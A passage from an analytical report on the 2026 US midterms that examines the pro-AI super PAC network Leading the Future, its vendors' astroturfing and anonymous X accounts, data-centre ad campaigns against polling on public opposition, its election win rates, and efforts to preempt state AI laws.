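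Johnston's evidence about who was behind the site was much weaker. He found only four posts on X that linked to it, and Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Acutus had quoted Hynes and published articles that suited Novus's clients, one of which was Targeted Victory, Zac Moffatt's consulting firm. These connections make a link to LTF plausible but do not show that LTF paid for anything. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called the links to OpenAI "circumstantial yet eyebrow-raising".

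LTF then admitted part of what Johnston had inferred. In a post quoted by Obsolete, it said that it did not use the site and had not known about it, but that a "third-party vendor used it without our knowledge". It said it had dismissed the vendor. LTF did not name the vendor in the post or explain what the vendor had used the site for.

That admission is much narrower than Johnston's headline, which said that "OpenAI's super PAC" appeared to be funding the site. Only about 15 per cent of the articles concerned AI. Many others favoured drug companies, the cryptocurrency industry or Republican Senate candidates, so Acutus looks more like a service with several clients than something LTF created.

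### Anonymous accounts on X

In June, Lorenz and Johnston connected Build American AI to two accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides of the AI debate. "Doomers are dumb" mocked "doomers," their opponents' name for people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. "John Doomer" posed as a doomer.

Some posts by John Doomer, an account linked to an industry group, had violent imagery. One showed an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911" two weeks before an attack on the property of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Industry insiders, including Chris Lehane of OpenAI, blamed critics' inflammatory "doomer" rhetoric for a Molotov cocktail thrown at Altman's home, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

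Transformer reported that Build American AI admitted one of its vendors was behind multiple anonymous accounts that Lorenz and Johnston had exposed. The admission came days after OpenAI's June 1 statement against astroturfing.

This is the clearest case of deception, though only half of it is astroturfing. "Doomers are dumb" was astroturfing because it made a paid message look like an ordinary person's opinion. "John Doomer" was an invented opponent, which makes real critics look dangerous rather than making the industry look popular.

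The Tech Oversight Project called the posts "false-flag calls for violence" that LTF had funded. The vendor's role is established, but its purpose remains unclear. John Doomer also boasted about mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage their data centres' cooling systems, which reads more like parody than incitement. The Tech Oversight Project said Vlasto and the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon had helped spread the network's posts. If so, they had seen the posts, but they may not have known who wrote them.

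Johnston had also alleged in May that much of the social media engagement with Think Big, LTF's Democratic super PAC, seemed to come from fake accounts posing as OnlyFans performers, according to *Big Tech’s PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents* (Jackson and Totoni, 2026). This is weaker evidence against the network, because fake accounts can promote a group's posts without the group paying them.

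### The defence and the critics' interests

In the network's favour, issue advertising is lawful and common, many of the people on the list are real, and LTF says it dismissed the vendor that used Acutus. These points don't fully explain why the network's vendors were involved in two separate deceptions within a few months. Even if its leaders ordered neither, they chose the vendors and were responsible for supervising them.

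The network's opponents also present themselves selectively. Transformer noted that Public First Action, part of the rival network, said it was fighting "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI.

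Johnston has a personal stake too, since he says an anonymous account linked to the same political operation targeted him. Neither he nor the Tech Oversight Project named their funders in their articles on these campaigns, and a reader asked Johnston to do so in a comment on his. Their interests are a good reason to be careful with their conclusions about motive and OpenAI, but not to doubt the findings that LTF and Build American AI confirmed.

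### Data-centre advertising and the polls

At the end of August 2026, Build American AI launched a campaign promoting data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The group planned to spend "millions of dollars" but gave no exact figure, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads About How AI Data Centers Are Actually Good* (Wilkins, 2026). It said it would expand the campaign as state legislatures prepared bills for 2027.

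Build American AI made some concessions to opponents in its message. According to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, the group praised Texas for making data-centre companies pay their own infrastructure costs and said that construction "must benefit communities first". It was less careful about jobs, claiming in one post that the jobs of people who build the infrastructure "are not temporary". Ecarma (2026) answered in *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* that most of the direct jobs are in construction and that even large sites usually need fewer than 200 permanent workers.

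Build American AI also said it had about $50 million in cash. If so, it had more than the $34 million in the network's FEC reports, and most of the network's money may have been in the part that discloses least.

Other groups have hidden more about their industry ties than Build American AI, which campaigned under its own name and had a public connection to LTF. Jackson and Totoni described one such group, Virginia Connects, which spent about $700,000 in a year promoting data centres to Virginians. Its tax form listed the head of the Data Center Coalition, an industry lobbying group, as its principal officer.

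The group suggested that it was its opponents who lacked real public support. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that "the loudest and most extreme voices" should not decide America's future. In one post, the group wrote that "China-aligned networks" had helped to stall $23.6 billion of projects. Chinese accounts have joined the argument, but DiResta wrote in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that China "didn't manufacture that opposition. It is leveraging it."

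Polls support DiResta's view that the opposition is real. Gallup's first survey on the subject, reported by The Washington Times (2026), found a large majority against local data centres, as did the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* and a Heatmap Pro poll described in NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found that more people also opposed than supported building them nationwide.

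| Poll | Sample | What it asked about | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, April 2026 | Voters | Building data centres across the US | 53% | 36% |
| Gallup, published May 2026 | US adults | An AI data centre near them | About 70% | 27% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adult citizens | New data centres in their area | 61% | 14% |
| Heatmap Pro, August 2026 | 2,045 registered voters | A new data centre near where they live | About 75% | Not given |
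| University of Virginia | Over 3,200 adults | "a new data center in your local area" to support AI | 65% | Under 20% |

Annenberg's figure for opposition is lower than Gallup's partly because a quarter of its respondents neither supported nor opposed construction. Among those who took a side, 81 per cent were against, compared with about 72 per cent in Gallup's poll. Heatmap's results are the best guide to the trend because Heatmap kept the same wording. Opposition in its polls rose from 42 per cent in August 2025 to about three-quarters a year later.

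A poll for ITIF, a technology policy think tank, had similar results. *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reported that 56 per cent of people planning to vote Democratic, and 44 per cent of those planning to vote Republican, would rather leave land undeveloped than have a data centre on it. The polling company, Public First, is not the political network of the same name.

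Leamer had predicted that AI would appeal to Americans "as people learn more" about it, and the Annenberg survey gives this some support. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54 per cent expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29 per cent of the heaviest users. But opinions varied with how much people used AI, not with how much they had heard about it, which is a problem for a campaign that relies on advertising. Even among the heaviest users, 60 per cent opposed a data centre in their area.

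## Did the spending change who was elected or what the law says?

LTF spent about 22 per cent of its election money on the campaign against Bores and nearly all the rest on supporting other candidates. Most of the candidates it supported won their primaries, but many would probably have won anyway. The candidate it spent the most supporting in the general election lost. By December 2026, Congress had not passed the national law LTF wanted.

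### The primaries

In the spring LTF claimed victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois. Its co-leader Zac Moffatt told Fox News that this success had allowed the network to "expand our footprint". According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), 25 of the 28 candidates the network had supported had won their primaries by July 9, two were still waiting for theirs and one had lost. The loser was Jesse Jackson Jr., whom Think Big had supported in Illinois with $1.4 million.

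Fortune (2026) reported that the AI and cryptocurrency industries "spent big and lost often" in Illinois. Most of that money did not come from LTF. Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, reported in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that crypto super PACs spent $10.3 million opposing Juliana Stratton in the Senate primary and $2.5 million opposing La Shawn Ford, a House candidate, and that both candidates won.

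LTF's record in primaries is good, but it is weak evidence of influence. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win. The Texas Tribune (2026) also found that AI super PACs in Texas, where American Mission was the largest AI-related spender as of mid-March, were running ads that did not mention AI. That was probably sensible, since AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey cited by Rogelberg. Candidates who win this way may be grateful to LTF, but voters have not endorsed its views on regulation.

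### The general election

LTF's biggest spending did not come in the general election, although Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had suggested in July that it might still lie ahead. LTF had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by October 26, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's analysis. Stan reported that WIRED put the final figure at about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and that LTF finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

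Two LTF super PACs spent $4.8 million, almost half as much as that $10 million, on one competitive race. They supported Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham had never run for office, but she took over much of Senator Lindsey Graham's political team, according to News From The States. She lost to the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

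Other totals for this race range from nearly $4.1 million, in White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), to $5.2 million, in Citation Needed's later count. Late filings probably explain much of the difference. White's figure includes the primary runoff, which Graham won, so not all the money went to a losing campaign.

LTF also spent $509,000 helping Laurie Buckhout win a Republican House primary in North Carolina. She then lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, after Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC that some OpenAI employees had funded, spent $612,000 against her. One ad attacked her for being backed by an AI super PAC, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026). In Montana, American Mission spent $590,428 on Aaron Flint, whose race was still too close to call on November 4.

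A few days before the election, Sledge reported in The Intercept that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. This figure covers both LTF and its rivals. LTF's own share ended up higher, since the $4.8 million it spent on Graham was about 13 per cent of its $37.6 million total for the whole campaign. Some of that money was spent after The Intercept's analysis, which may also have rated South Carolina as safe.

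Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, as *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) reported on October 5. Altman had reason to distance OpenAI from LTF by then, but he was also criticising a project that OpenAI's president had paid for.

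Local votes on data centres were even more one-sided than the polls. In June, 86 per cent of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban, according to The Tech Oversight Project. In November, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reported. These results suggest the public mood but don't measure LTF's influence, since it campaigned mainly for candidates and a national law. Places that hold such votes are also probably more hostile to data centres than the country as a whole.

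### Why a win rate misleads

A super PAC can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC on which LTF was modelled, claimed a success rate of about 92 per cent in 2026. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had gone to losing campaigns.

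LTF's figures have the same weakness. The table counts a race as a success if the candidate LTF supported won or the one it opposed lost. Any maximum in the table is calculated as if LTF got the result it wanted in every race except Jackson's, Graham's and Buckhout's.

| What is counted | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supported candidates' primaries decided by July 9 | 25 of 26 | 96% |
| All races in 2026 | At most 47 of 50 | 94% |
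| All election spending | At most $30.5 million of $37.6 million | 81% |
| Spending in support of candidates | At most $22.3 million of $29.4 million | 76% |
| Competitive general elections called by November 4 | 0 of 2 | 0% |

The difference between 81 and 76 per cent comes from Bores, whose defeat counts as a success in the higher figure, although LTF may not have caused it and the winner also supports AI regulation. The last row uses the definition in White's *Election results*, which treats a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning towards one party. LTF paid for Buckhout's successful primary, not her general election campaign. Two races are too few for a meaningful rate, but they do show how rarely LTF spent money where it could have changed a result in November.

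LTF's approach has some merit. In a safe seat the primary is often the only real contest, as it was in Manhattan, so money spent there can affect who wins the seat. White accepts that donations to likely winners can buy or reward loyalty. It will be easier to judge whether they have done so when the new Congress votes on AI.

White also counted nine losses for all the crypto and AI groups combined in the first twelve competitive general elections called, but LTF spent money in only two of those races. Of the $74.7 million spent on the losing side, $64 million was crypto money in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat.

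Public First, LTF's direct rival, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own side had losses too. Fortune's tally of the closest races, cited by Stan, found that most Republicans backed by either side of the AI fight lost. Public First had spent $960,000 supporting Rhett Marques in an Alabama primary, and he then lost the general election. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress, and a strong Democratic year would have hurt LTF's Republicans regardless of their views on AI.

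### The attempt to override state laws

In November 2025 Republicans in Congress tried again to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The Senate had voted 99 to 1 against the previous attempt. The new attempt also failed, despite Leading the Future's $10 million advertising campaign.

President Trump then tried to achieve some of the same goals without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It did not repeal any state law, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no power to do so.

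Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which existing federal rules would override state AI laws that conflict with them. EPIC replied that the commission, like the president, had no authority to do this.

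The most serious proposal in Congress came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate the businesses that use AI and apply their general laws.

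The Tech Oversight Project complained that the draft would replace "a state floor with a federal ceiling". A ceiling stops states from demanding more than federal law does, whereas a floor sets a minimum that they can add to. If Congress required developers to report dangerous incidents within 72 hours, for example, New York's 24-hour deadline for incidents that put lives at imminent risk would survive under a floor but not under a ceiling.

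On November 19, after the election, Trahan proposed making the federal law a floor. This would only partly help LTF, because developers would have one set of minimum rules but would still have to follow stricter state laws, the patchwork that LTF set out to end.

Preemption still has some support in both parties. Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, told CNBC in July that it was "going to be the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing", which does not rule out a law that replaces state rules with federal ones. Brad Carson of Public First, which has fought preemption, said it would be natural as part of a comprehensive federal law.

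No such law had passed by December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, although a federal standard is possible. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation, Londono (2026) pointed out that any bill would also have to survive a veto from Trump, who prefers light regulation too. A deal would therefore probably need stronger safeguards than Trump has asked for and more preemption than many Democrats want.

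LTF's main purpose was to replace the state laws, and a slow-moving Congress leaves them in force. Rogelberg wrote that such a Congress favours LTF, and it does protect the industry from strict federal rules.

### Why LTF endorsed state laws

The network endorsed the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 in mid-2026. The simplest of several possible explanations is that the RAISE Act had become weaker. LTF supported the final version for that reason, according to CNBC, but still opposed Bores because he had wanted a stricter one. Josh Vlasto, LTF's other co-leader, cited the endorsement as evidence that the network was not against state laws.

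That explains LTF's view of the RAISE Act but not the timing, since Hochul had signed the changes in March. OpenAI's switch to supporting SB 315 fits the timing better, because Build American AI endorsed the bill shortly after OpenAI did, as Transformer reported. OpenAI had earlier supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability, and some of its employees had objected.

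Andreessen Horowitz did not make the same change, and Transformer argued that LTF was now under pressure to please two groups of funders who disagreed. This would explain why the network spoke more warmly about some state laws while still funding candidates opposed to strict regulation. The endorsements also risked little, because both measures had already passed.

Public hostility to AI may have made a softer position more attractive, but it doesn't explain why LTF chose these particular laws. OpenAI had suggested them, among others, as models for a federal standard. If states pass similar laws and Congress then copies them, companies still get a single set of rules. LTF could therefore have changed its tactics without giving up its main goal, and Vlasto was still calling for a "broad, national, consistent framework" in July.

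### Did fear of LTF change any bills?

Deterrence is hard to detect, because a legislator who decides not to introduce a bill usually leaves no evidence.

The RAISE Act is the case that most suggests the spending changed a law, because Hochul signed a weakened version about a month after LTF named Bores as its target. But technology companies were also lobbying her directly, and California's law was a ready model for a compromise. No public evidence shows that she or the legislators acted out of fear of LTF.

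Colorado also weakened its AI law in 2026. Broadband Breakfast reported that the state replaced the law in May while facing lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits are a more obvious explanation for the change than LTF's election spending.

Several legislators kept working on AI bills despite the opposition. While LTF was attacking Bores, he was the Assembly sponsor of a bill restricting how chatbots interact with children, which passed both houses of the New York legislature unanimously. Child safety is an easier cause than rules for AI developers, but Illinois passed such rules too, in SB 315. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican, to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios reported that he criticised AI super PAC money during his state Senate campaign and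 won. He said he would keep working on AI policy.

LTF also seems to have lost interest in making examples of candidates. Someone familiar with the network's strategy, quoted in an article republished by Encode AI, said it was unlikely to attack another candidate as it had attacked Bores. Its spending records support this, since he remained its only major target. Legislators considering AI bills in 2027 will know that LTF has seriously attacked only one candidate, and that the attacks brought him national attention.

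Many candidates appear to have expected to gain votes by criticising the industry. The Tech Oversight Project counted 136 federal and governors' races with ads about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such ads from 2020 to 2024. It argued that campaigns would not have paid for these ads without first testing them on voters. However, the group wants Democrats to keep using this message, and its count includes ads about data centres and electricity bills as well as AI.

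Bores told The Intercept that the money spent on his race "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Carson told CNBC that he was seeing more AI bills in Congress, but he linked this to concern about powerful new models. If the spending deterred some legislators from introducing AI bills, growing public concern could have hidden this by leading others to introduce more.
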